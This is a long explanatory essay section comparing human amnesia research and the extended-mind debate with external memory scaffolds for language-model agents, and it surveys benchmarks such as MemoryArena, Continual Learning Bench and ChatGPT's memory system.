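Nayebi's theorem shows that some tasks require memory, but not necessarily memory of particular events. Researchers can study this further in people with amnesia, some of whom have lost most of their episodic memory but kept many other abilities. Some patients also rely on notes and reminders, which help them in roughly the way a scaffold helps a model.

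### Amnesia in adults

The best-known patient in memory research is Henry Molaison, known as H.M. during his lifetime. To relieve his epilepsy, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both of Molaison's temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. Afterwards H.M. could not recognise the hospital staff, find his way to the bathroom or recall what had happened during the day, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*. His personality and general knowledge remained intact, and he could still learn new motor skills.

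Another patient, K.C., lost nearly all of both hippocampi in a 1981 motorcycle accident that also damaged several other parts of his brain. *Memory as Social Glue* describes his intellect, language, visual perception and working memory as intact. He still knew most of the facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself. But according to *Eliminating episodic memory?*, he could not recollect a single event from his life, even from before the accident.

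Neither man's loss was purely episodic, because both also had trouble learning new facts. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to teach H.M. eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy people learned them in 7.3 trials on average, but H.M. had learned none after 20, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335. In a later study he recognised the names of some people who had become famous since his operation, though he might not know whether such a person was a man or a woman. K.C. could also learn new facts, but slowly, according to *Content-specific vulnerability of recent episodic memories in Alzheimer's disease*.

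### Growing up with amnesia

H.M. and K.C. both reached adulthood with an ordinary memory, so they can't show whether a person could become intelligent without one. In 1997 the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people who provide better evidence because they suffered damage to the hippocampus earlier, one at birth, another by the age of four and the third at nine.

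Their hippocampi had only 43 to 61 per cent of the normal volume, while the surrounding cortex looked healthy. Duff and colleagues note that a reduction of about 40 per cent probably means nearly all the neurons in the hippocampus have died. All three did very badly on memory tests using stories, word lists and drawings. But they attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. Researchers had expected such early damage to devastate a child's intellectual development.

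Later studies found the same pattern, now called developmental amnesia, in more people. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, report 18 patients' scores on scales where the population average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The patients' mean IQ was 95, but their mean memory score was 61, compared with 108 for the control group. Their working memory, reading and arithmetic were normal, and they did very well on vocabulary tests.

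Their daily lives are much harder than you would expect from their IQ scores. As children, these patients forgot instructions, lost their belongings, failed to deliver messages and got lost in new surroundings. They also forgot birthday parties, family holidays and what the teacher had covered in class. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* adds that children and adolescents with the condition cannot become as independent as their peers, and depend heavily on their families and teachers.

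A patient called Jon shows how knowledge of facts can hide a loss of episodic memory. He often travelled by underground to the researchers' laboratory in London, taking a lift from the platform to the street. One day the lift was out of order and he had to climb 171 steps, but when he arrived he told the researchers he had taken the lift. When they asked how he knew, he answered, "I always take the lift!" He knew what usually happened on these journeys but could not remember the one he had just made.

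In one of several experiments on how such patients learn facts, Jon had slightly better general knowledge than the eight undergraduates he was compared with, but he learned new facts more slowly. The undergraduates could reliably recall theirs after three trials, while Jon recalled only half of his after six. Twelve weeks later, Jon recalled 17 per cent of the facts from the first session and 33 per cent of those from the second, compared with 20 and 41 per cent for the undergraduates. The gap had narrowed because the undergraduates had forgotten much of what they learned, while Jon had forgotten little.

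The patients also retain more than they can recall without a good cue. After repeated study of short texts, three of them could answer only about 35 per cent of the questions, but a week later they still recognised more than 80 per cent of the right answers in a multiple-choice test. In an unpublished experiment that Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe, four patients practised with multiple-choice questions about similar material and later answered 85 per cent of the same questions without the choices. But when the researchers asked them to report what they remembered with no prompts, they struggled and became upset.

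Psychologists disagree about how these patients acquired so much knowledge. Larry Squire and Stuart Zola suggested that they had some episodic memory left, enough to learn facts slowly and laboriously. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998), in *Episodic and Declarative Memory*, argued that the patients didn't need it, because information can enter semantic memory without first passing through episodic memory. On their view, remembering events depends on knowing facts.

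Jon's case is complicated because he has genuine memories of a very small number of events. Duff and colleagues also dispute how normal the patients' semantic memory is. They point out that nobody has repeatedly shown a patient with hippocampal amnesia learning new facts of every kind at a normal rate and in normal amounts. Old knowledge seems to be impaired too. When asked to list the features of common words such as "shirt", adults with amnesia produced only half as many as other people.

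The children's progress at school therefore shows that a person can acquire a great deal of knowledge with very poor episodic memory, but not that someone with none could do the same.

### Imagination and reasoning

Amnesia can also make it hard to imagine things that have not happened. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when H.M. was asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". K.C. could not imagine his own future either.

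In 2007 Demis Hassabis, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his colleagues asked patients with damage to the hippocampus to imagine new scenes in detail, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. Healthy people described rich and coherent scenes, but the patients' scenes were fragmented. *From memory to prospection* notes that some patients could imagine only the sky.

Two common explanations have different implications for whether imagination needs episodic memory. Some researchers think we imagine the future by recombining details of remembered events, so a person without such memories lacks the material. Hassabis's group suggested instead that the hippocampus assembles scenes, and that both remembering and imagining depend on this. If they are right, the patients' difficulty imagining the beach does not show that imagination requires memories of the past, because the same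 injury may have damaged both abilities.

The evidence about imagination is also inconsistent. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, discuss P01, a man who could imagine such experiences normally despite dense amnesia and the loss of half the volume of both hippocampi. Scans showed activity in his remaining hippocampal tissue, which may have been enough to support this ability. *From memory to prospection* says that H.C., a woman with developmental amnesia, could not imagine future events. Another study reports the opposite in its title, *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*.

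Amnesia seems to do less harm to reasoning about what might have been. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) gave patients with hippocampal damage two tasks in which they had to find plausible alternatives to a complex event without drawing on memories of their own lives. The patients did about as well as healthy people, with a subtle difference. They could take an event apart, add elements, recombine them and change the order in which things happened. This combines counterfactual reasoning, the third level of Pearl's ranking, with something like modular composition. So in humans, at least, severe damage to episodic memory need not destroy the other two faculties.

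Amnesia can make it hard to solve problems that take a long time. In The New York Review of Books, the neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient called Jimmie, who had no difficulty with complex puzzles he could solve quickly but forgot what he was doing if a puzzle took much time. Amnesia may also cause trouble with problems that call for new ideas. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* argues that creative thinking depends on the same rapid recombination of stored material as imagination does. But this is partly an inference from how the hippocampus works, and Mullally and Maguire's patients could recombine the elements of an event.

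Some people with amnesia can do demanding work. Undark's *forgotten not gone* describes a woman called Angie who managed projects for a living and was apparently very good at it, though she could not say what kind of projects they were, what the job entailed or what her salary was. She could drive familiar routes, but if there was a detour she had to turn round and go home.

It is therefore hard to argue that general intelligence requires normal episodic memory by definition. Somebody with developmental amnesia would probably lose many of the memory-storage points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, but few people would deny that she is generally intelligent. The claim that certain behaviour requires episodic memory is much easier to defend. For example, Jon could not say how he had reached the street that morning, and he could not have worked it out from any amount of general knowledge about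 underground stations.

### Diaries and smartphones

If a notebook could make up for what these patients lack, that would be a good argument for scaffolds. *Metamemory* summarises three small trials of smartphones as memory aids, but all were in people with declining memory, not patients like H.M. or Jon.

The largest trial lasted four weeks and had 52 participants, who learned to use either a reminder app or a voice recorder. Both are meant to help with prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time, such as taking a pill after lunch. The participants forgot fewer of the things they had planned to do and managed better in daily life. *Metamemory* says that they had mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia, but *Can mobile health apps with smartphones and tablets be the new frontier* says that they had mild dementia.

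Another trial divided 22 people with Alzheimer's disease into two groups, one using a smartphone calendar and the other a paper calendar. The smartphone group missed fewer planned events. The researchers thought that the phone reduced mental effort and increased motivation. A phone can also sound an alarm, while a paper calendar helps only people who remember to look at it. In a third study, of ten people, the smartphone sounded an alarm at a set time to bring the person to it, then displayed a short message that helped with the task.

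The main ability people regained in these trials was carrying out plans, which is valuable but a small part of what episodic memory does. Somebody also has to enter the plan before the patient forgets it, and choose a time for the alarm. A patient with severe amnesia may need a relative or carer to do this. The trials do not show that an aid could replace the family members and teachers that young people with developmental amnesia depend on.

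A further problem is that Jon did not know he had forgotten anything when he made his mistake about the lift. Even if he had written "lift broken, took the stairs" in a diary, he would have had no reason to check it, because he already had a confident answer. A written record helps only if something prompts the person to consult it, and a false belief that feels like knowledge makes that less likely.

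### How a model differs from a patient

People often compare language models to patients with amnesia, and the comparison is partly fair. Like the patient H.M., a model has a lot of general knowledge but cannot remember yesterday's conversation on its own.

But people with amnesia can still learn in several lasting ways that a model with fixed weights cannot. H.M. learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room every day. According to *Like a rolling stone*, people with profound amnesia can also learn whether an experience was good or bad and use this in later decisions, which helps them form lasting relationships. Angie knew she had to watch out for one of her co-workers, although she couldn't say how she had come to feel that way.

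In an experiment by Duff and her colleagues, four patients with amnesia each played a game with a friend or spouse, describing abstract figures so that the partner could put matching cards in the same order. Over repeated rounds the patients developed short names for the figures, such as "siesta man" for one that looked like a person lying against a tree. They became faster at the same rate as healthy people and retained what they had learned six months later. They did much worse when the partner invented the names, probably because those names seemed arbitrary to them. Unlike these patients, a model with fixed weights would start the game afresh in every new conversation.

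These differences make the human cases weaker evidence for scaffolding. A patient who uses a diary well has probably formed a habit of using it, which is itself a form of lasting learning. Jon's general knowledge kept growing throughout his life, although each new fact took him longer to learn. So even the most severe cases do not show that notes alone are enough for a system that learns nothing else after training.

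Jimmie forgot a puzzle if it took too long, but a model can refer back to everything in its context window, which may hold hundreds of pages. A model therefore resembles H.M. more between tasks than during a single long one.

### Otto's notebook

Even if a notebook worked perfectly for someone with amnesia, it would be unclear whether that person remembered things or only looked them up. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the notebook can be part of the person's mind.

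Clark and Chalmers begin with thinking in general. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in one's head, but only about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If an implant in the brain did the same job, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

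Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say Otto believed it too, even before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

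Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They reply that this adds "one step too many" to every explanation of what he does, since nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believed the address was in her memory.

They do not think that every written record counts. Otto's notebook meets four conditions:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
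- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They regard the fourth condition as debatable, since people may also acquire beliefs without noticing. A guidebook that Otto looked at once would not qualify. Most of the internet would not qualify either, though a few files on somebody's computer might.

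One objection is that Otto could lose his notebook, while Inga takes her memory everywhere. Clark and Chalmers accept that reliability matters, but point out that Inga's memory isn't perfectly reliable either, since she can't use it when she is asleep and a surgeon could damage it. Another objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, whereas Inga simply remembers. They answer that this assumes the notebook is outside his mind, which is the point in dispute. If Otto and the notebook form one system, reading is how information moves within it.

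The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim about thinking from the claim about beliefs, and considers the second more contentious. The best-known critics, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reject both. They say that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A pencil helps a mathematician calculate, but it does not follow that the pencil calculates. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks on paper have meaning only because people agree on how to read them.

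Clark replies that his argument never rested on connection alone, and that the notebook counts because of how its entries guide Otto. On meaning, he points out that people can also think with conventional symbols in their heads. A student may solve a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles, and that picture is part of her thinking even though the circles represent sets only by convention.

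Robert Rupert objects that human memory has many features that notebooks lack. For instance, people remember a word better if they came up with it themselves, and learning one set of word pairs can make it harder to learn another that reuses some of the words. A science of memory that also covered notebooks would have to leave out such findings. Rupert thinks it is simpler to say that Otto's mind is in his head and that he uses a notebook as a tool. Clark answers that these are details of how human memory happens to work, and that we would still say a Martian remembered things if its memory had none of these quirks.

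Clark's answer is convincing if the question is what should count as a belief. But Rupert is right that the differences can matter, and some affect performance. Jon could not recall his earlier journeys, but he had learned from them that he always took the lift. A diary could hold an entry for every journey, but it would not contain the general rule until somebody read the entries and worked it out. Ben, who thinks no list can capture a gardener's feel for a plant, could use Jon as an example of what notes tend to miss.

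Otto can reach the museum whether his notebook counts as memory or as a tool. The dispute therefore matters most to people who hold that memory must, by definition, be inside the weights. If Clark and Chalmers are right, these people need a better reason than where the record is stored. Even if Rupert is right and they can refuse to call a notes file memory, they still have to show that a system with such a file performs worse.

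A model's notes file can meet some of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The model consults its notes more reliably than Otto consults his notebook if the scaffold puts them into the context window every time, but if the model has to decide when to search a large file, it may act without searching it. Automatic acceptance of the notes is risky when other people can write to the file, so developers may not want it. Nobody knows whether a model consciously accepts anything, though Clark and Chalmers might not insist on that condition. Even if the file qualifies, the memory would belong to the system rather than the model, because the same weights can serve thousands of other users, each with a different file.

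## Memory kept outside the model

Otto decides what to write in his notebook and looks things up out of habit, but a language model with fixed weights needs a scaffold to organise the writing, searching and reading. Most memory scaffolds work in a similar way, and an example with two software faults shows how they help and where they go wrong.

An AI agent maintains the software of an online shop in New York. On Monday, the owner complains that the daily sales report lists orders placed after 8 pm under the next day. The agent changes the report's date format, which doesn't help. It then finds that the database records times in UTC, the international standard, which is four hours ahead of New York in summer, so an order placed at 8 pm is recorded as midnight. The agent makes the report subtract four hours, and the dates are correct.

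On Friday, customers complain that vouchers valid until midnight stop working in the evening. The voucher program gets today's date from the database, but from 8 pm the database returns tomorrow's. This fault has the same cause as the one repaired on Monday, so an agent that remembers that repair can skip most of the investigation.

### How Monday's record reaches Friday's task

*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a test that arranges a software project's bugs in sequence, describes a typical memory scaffold. After each attempted repair, the scaffold stores a summary of the problem, the solution and the reasons for it, along with the tools the agent used and whether the repair worked. Monday's record might read: "Orders placed after 8 pm appeared under the next day. Changing the date format did not help. The database runs on UTC, four hours ahead of local time. I subtracted four hours, and the tests passed."

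The scaffold then indexes the record for later retrieval. A separate neural network, called an embedding model, converts the text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the scaffold can calculate how closely two texts are related. A common measure treats the lists as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

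When Friday's task begins, the scaffold converts the new complaint into numbers too and fetches the k closest records, where k is a small number the developer sets. The scaffold in *SWE-Bench-CL* gives priority to records from the same project. It puts the records at the start of the model's instructions, up to a fixed length, and notes how relevant each one is and whether that attempt succeeded. If Monday's record is included, the model reads about the database's clock before it opens any files. It checks how the voucher program gets the date, recognises the mistake and subtracts four hours.

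A scaffold that runs for months also has to revise its stored records. After Friday it could merge the two records into a rule: "The database keeps UTC, so convert each timestamp before using its date." The rule will help more with a third fault than either record would. But if the scaffold deletes the originals, the agent can no longer say what it repaired on Monday or what it tried first. It would be like Jon, who knew that he always took the lift but not that he had just climbed the stairs.

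A bad rule can do more harm than a bad record, because the agent will apply the rule to many tasks. The scaffold in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each instruction the model proposes before storing it.

### How the record gets lost

Suppose the scaffold had written only "Fixed wrong dates in the sales report. Tests passed." Friday's search may well find this record, but the record doesn't mention the database's clock, and no later step can restore that detail. In terms of Nayebi's theorem, the memory has merged Monday with every other day when the agent corrected a date.

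Summaries cause this kind of trouble. In *MemoryArena*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on chains of tasks where later tasks depend on earlier ones. Some chains required exact details, such as an intermediate result in a proof or the time of a dinner. On these chains, agents whose memory programs summarized earlier sessions lost accuracy faster from task to task than agents that searched stored records of those sessions.

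Even if Monday's record is complete, the search can miss it. Friday's complaint is about vouchers, and the shop has old records of other voucher problems. If k is 3, and the records about a misspelt code, a double discount and an expired offer score 0.71, 0.66 and 0.64, the search returns those three and leaves out Monday's record, which scores 0.52. Monday's record scores lower because the search ranks texts by topic, and the two faults have little in common except their cause, which the agent doesn't yet know on Friday.

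One of He and colleagues' shopping tasks shows the same failure. An agent had bought a compact soundbar and now needed a wall mount for a television. According to the instructions, a compact soundbar goes with a swivel mount, not a low-profile one. The agent's search used BM25, which matches words, and returned the compatibility rules but not the earlier purchase. The agent noted that it didn't know which soundbar it had bought and chose a low-profile mount. The same model bought the right mount when it had the full history in its context window.

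In a third version, the search finds a complete record that is no longer true. Suppose the voucher program had correctly subtracted four hours all along, and on Wednesday a colleague switched the database to New York time. The program still subtracts four hours, so vouchers now work until 4 am. The right fix is to delete the subtraction. But according to Monday's record, the database is four hours ahead, so an agent that trusts the record may subtract another four hours, which would let vouchers work until 8 am.

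*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where the columns have cryptic names and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the test renames the tables and reformats the columns. Asawa and colleagues report that the systems they tested often stuck to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

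A scaffold avoids the trouble Jon would have had with a diary, because it can search the stored records at the start of every task, whether or not the model requests it. But when the search returns three plausible records about vouchers, nothing in them indicates that a more useful one exists.

### Four designs and the five properties of episodic memory

The scaffold in *SWE-Bench-CL* retrieves records by similarity. A simpler design puts the full history into the context window every time. On Friday, the model can then read Monday's investigation word for word, including the failed attempt, along with everything else from that week. No details are lost when a record is written or missed in a search, but the model has to read more each day, and at some point the history no longer fits.

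A third design gives the model a notes file that it edits itself. The scaffold includes the current notes in the model's input at each step, and the model can add, correct or delete entries. It can therefore replace the line about UTC after Wednesday's change, but only if it identifies the change as relevant.

Compaction mainly lets an agent keep working on a long task. When the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex do this automatically. By Friday, the record of Monday's repair may have been summarized several times, each time to help with whatever the agent was doing then.

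To judge whether such designs amount to episodic memory, one needs a list of what episodic memory does. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that long-running agents need it and list five properties:

- **Long-term storage.** The memory remains available after any amount of further experience.
- **Explicit reasoning.** The agent can answer questions about the memory and reason with it.
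- **Single-shot learning.** One exposure is enough.
- **Instance-specific memories.** The memory is of a particular sequence of events, distinct from similar ones.
- **Contextual memories.** The memory includes when, where and why the event happened.

They say that human semantic memory has only long-term storage and explicit reasoning, while working memory and the context window have every property except long-term storage. In the table below, the ratings for full history and retrieval are theirs. They do not rate notes files or compaction, so the ratings in those rows come from applying their definitions to how the designs work.

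| Design | Long-term storage | Explicit reasoning | Single-shot learning | Instance-specific memories | Contextual memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval by similarity | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Notes the model edits | Yes | Yes | If the model makes a note at the time | If the note describes the event | If the note includes them |
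| Compaction | Only for what survives each summary | Yes | Yes, until a summary omits it | Often lost | Often lost |

The "no" for retrieval is too harsh a verdict on the design, because it applies to basic versions that cut text into pieces and store them with little information about where they came from. Pink and colleagues mention a chat system that stores the time of each conversation, and a scaffold could also record who was present and why the agent did what it did. The "unclear" for single-shot learning is partly due to a lack of evidence, since they say researchers have rarely tested these systems for it.

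A scaffold that combined a complete, dated log with a good search could therefore have all five properties without any change to the model's weights. Pink and colleagues consider both this option and the possibility that context windows will become long enough. They object that nobody can know in advance how far back an agent will need to look, that very long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and that an outside store will grow until the scaffold has to discard some of it. They want the system to transfer stored memories into the weights periodically, which is a form of learning after deployment.

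The objection about storage is weak for text. An agent that read and wrote 100,000 words a day for ten years would accumulate about two gigabytes of text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Finding the right passage and using it well are harder than storing the text.

### Tests of recall and tests of use

For several years, researchers mostly tested memory by asking questions. In LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two widely used tests, a system receives long records of conversations and answers questions about them, such as where a speaker said she had moved. The system takes no actions, so a wrong answer doesn't affect what comes next. He et al. say that current memory systems come close to full marks on such tests. *Hindsight is 20/20* also used questions about past conversations to measure the gain from its memory layer.

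*MemoryArena*, the test by He and colleagues, has 701 tasks with about seven sub-tasks each. The agent does each sub-task in a new session, so it has to rely on its memory for anything it learned earlier.

In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products one after another, each of which has to be compatible with the earlier ones. In the travel tasks, it plans a trip for one person at a time, and a later traveller may ask for a breakfast within 10 per cent of the price of somebody else's lunch. The search tasks add one condition at a time to a question about an obscure person or thing. For the mathematics and physics tasks, specialists broke the main result of a research paper into a chain of smaller results, which the agent has to derive in order.

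GPT-5-mini, with its full history in the context window, completed only 16 per cent of tasks on average over the five kinds. With the best of the nine memory and retrieval programs, it completed 20 per cent, and with Mem0, a popular memory program, 13 per cent. Yet *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds* (2026), an anonymous explainer, cites a score of 91.6 on LoCoMo reported by Mem0's own developers. The two figures may come from different versions of the program and different models, but the gap is so large that a good recall score is clearly weak evidence that an agent can use what it recalls.

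The memory programs may not have caused all these failures. In a test by He and colleagues, agents with the full history also received the correct results of all earlier sub-tasks and short descriptions of how to proceed. Success rose from 26 to 42 per cent in mathematics, from 6 to 11 in search, from 0 to 5 in travel and from 1 to about 3 in shopping. Most tasks still failed, even though the agents had almost everything useful that a memory could have supplied.

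In the travel tasks in *MemoryArena*, agents with the full history met 48 per cent of the requests that did not depend on anyone else's plans, but only 15 per cent of those at the end of the longest chains of dependent plans. These figures count only cases in which the earlier plans in the chain were correct. The agents had all the information in front of them, so the difficulty must lie in reasoning over it. *MemoryArena* therefore measures reasoning as well as memory, and its low scores understate how well scaffolds remember.

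The design of the tasks also adds to the difficulty. One search task begins by asking for a person whose first degree came from a different university than the later ones, which fits millions of people. An agent answered "Barack Obama". It kept this bad guess in memory through later conditions about a scientific paper and an award in geobiology, and finally named him with 95 per cent confidence.

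### Better models and better memory

He and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so we can compare the effect of changing the model with that of changing the memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. For travel, where every agent failed every task, it gives the share of requests met. The similarity search uses embeddings, as in the shop example. Letta is a memory program that condenses past sessions.

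| Model and memory | Shopping | Travel (requests met) | Search | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, full history | 1 | 52 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, similarity search | 0 | 50 | 23 | 25 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, Letta | 0 | 35 | 16 | 11 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 13 | 89 | 6 | 37 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, similarity search | 4 | 42 | 27 | 37 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Letta | 0 | 15 | 23 | 16 | 40 |

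With the full history, the stronger model did much better at travel, mathematics and shopping, but no better at search. The search tasks have by far the longest histories, averaging about 122,000 tokens per task, and similarity search raised both models' scores on them from 6 per cent to over 20. He and colleagues suggest that in very long contexts the model's attention spreads too thinly and early mistakes carry over into later steps, while similarity search retrieves only what matters. The physics scores come from 20 problems, so the differences there may be due to chance.

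He and colleagues conclude that memory designs compare the same way for both models. The ranking is broadly the same, but the gaps between designs differ. On travel tasks, replacing the full history with similarity search lowered GPT-5-mini's score by two points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 47. Claude, the stronger model, made good use of the complete record, so it lost more when the scaffold supplied only parts of it.

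A weak model gains little from any memory design. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a range of memory systems. The model met between 2.6 and 4.0 per cent of the requests, whichever system it used. Someone who tested memory designs only on that model would wrongly conclude that the design doesn't matter.

Asawa and colleagues separate the two influences in another way. They run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated history and once starting afresh each time, and calculate:

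gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, a gain of 25 per cent. A model that learns nothing has a gain of zero, however high its score.

The tests covered six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and the spread of disease, and models including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The simplest design, which gave the model its full history, produced the highest gain, 25.4 per cent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model gained 18.2 per cent with a notes file that it edited itself, and its overall score was then only slightly above that of GPT-5.4 with no memory. ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after each problem, ranked tenth with a gain of 8.6 per cent and cost more than any other system, at about $63 per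 run.

These models are already behind the best of late 2026, but the result still weakens the case for memory software. However, providing the full history can work better only while it fits into the context window and the model can find the relevant information in it. The search tasks in *MemoryArena* suggest that this advantage can disappear at around a hundred thousand tokens, far less than a human employee experiences in a year.

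Notes can also work much better than they did in that test. *What is Memory-Augmented LLMs?*, an online survey, describes StateLM, a model that takes notes on what it reads and then deletes material from its context window. According to the survey, StateLM scored 52 per cent on research tasks where standard models scored 5. Compaction also works fairly well. *Context Language Models* (2026) tested a new way of managing the context window on Qwen3.6-27B, with the window limited to 32,000 tokens. On one set of programming tasks, the new method only matched Codex-style summaries, though it used less computation. On an easier set, it beat them by 73.7 to 67.0 per cent.

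The clearest evidence that memory design matters by itself comes from Cheng and colleagues. Their agent repaired programs over 12 rounds in which the same families of faults kept returning. One comparison held constant the instructions the model proposed and the scaffold's decisions about which to keep, and varied only whether the agent retrieved instructions from one memory shared by all tasks or only those from the same family of faults. Restricting retrieval this way raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

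In 27 further pairs of runs, the separated memory beat the common one by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the common memory did slightly worse than no updates at all. An instruction that helps with one kind of fault can evidently mislead the agent about another. In the shop, "subtract four hours" works for anything that reads the database's clock but is wrong for a program that gets the time from the customer's phone.

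*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found similar harm in a broader test that covers programming, research and language tasks. It compares task sequences arranged so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful in later ones with sequences where any such reuse is left to chance. The arranged sequences show clearly which memory designs learn more. In the other sequences, the designs are hard to tell apart, the gains are often small, and memory sometimes makes agents do worse. The paper also introduces a memory that stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experiences.

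*AdMem* (2026) likewise finds that long-term memory helps when similar situations recur, and that the benefit varies with how much knowledge the tasks share. Some reports on memory scaffolds are therefore enthusiastic and others disappointing partly because they test different tasks. Memory is much more useful to an agent that looks after one shop for a year, and sees related faults repeatedly, than to one that gets a random assortment of jobs.

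When experience does carry over, agents can learn from it with fixed weights. *CLIN* (2023) showed this early on with an agent that kept a memory across attempts in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for simple science tasks such as growing a plant. On repeated attempts at the same task, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that reflects on its mistakes, by 23 points. Its memory also raised its scores on first attempts at new tasks by 13 points, and updating the memory added another 7. These results count against the view that lasting improvement requires changing the weights, though the world was small and the tasks were closely related.

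### Memory in ChatGPT

Hundreds of millions of people now use a memory of this kind. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has developed. The first version, from April 2024, was a list of saved facts. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes but forgot everything else. The saved facts also went out of date.

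In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that it calls dreaming. It summarizes what may be useful later from many past conversations, so users no longer have to ask ChatGPT to remember something. At first it only supplemented the saved facts, because it did not work well enough alone. The whole memory system is now based on the 2026 version. OpenAI says it cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made it affordable to offer them the feature.

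Dreaming moves most of the effort from writing and searching memories to revising them. OpenAI's example is a memory that reads "You're going to Singapore in July" before the trip and "You went to Singapore in July 2026" afterwards. Without this revision, a system might recommend a restaurant in Singapore after the user has returned to California. Users can also read and correct the summary, so they can catch errors that the model would not notice.

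OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT uses facts from earlier conversations, follows the user's preferences and takes account of the passing of time. It reports improvements in all three, but it is testing its own product. The tests also measure whether answers are helpful, not whether ChatGPT can recall a particular conversation. An answer can take account of a user's love of wildlife photography using only that general fact. Much of what dreaming produces is therefore closer to semantic memory, although the dated trip to Singapore is somewhat like an episodic memory.

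The revision can also introduce errors. If the user cancelled her trip without telling ChatGPT, a memory that changed "going" to the past tense when July ended would record a trip that never happened. A test that queries a finished memory would not reveal how the error got there. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* criticises existing tests in general for hiding how a memory consolidates, reorganises and forgets over time. Tracing the mistake would require the original conversation, in which she said only that she planned to go.

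## Learning that changes the model's weights

A memory scaffold can give a model a record of past events, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Critics object that notes record events without building skill. In a June 2025 blog post, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compared learning from notes to a saxophone lesson in which a student plays once and goes home after her first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody learns to play well this way, however detailed the notes become, because each student would have to practise, listen and adjust.

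Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect anyone to solve it within a few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Amodei said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the problem doesn't need a separate solution. He expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

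Research published by late 2026 does not support Douglas's forecast. In June, after their tests on Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues still called reliable learning from experience an open problem. In November, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) reported in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that a model improved when they changed its weights during use, but improved more when they left the weights alone and put records of its earlier attempts into the context window. Douglas might still count a good memory scaffold as a satisfying solution, in which case his forecast was closer to correct.

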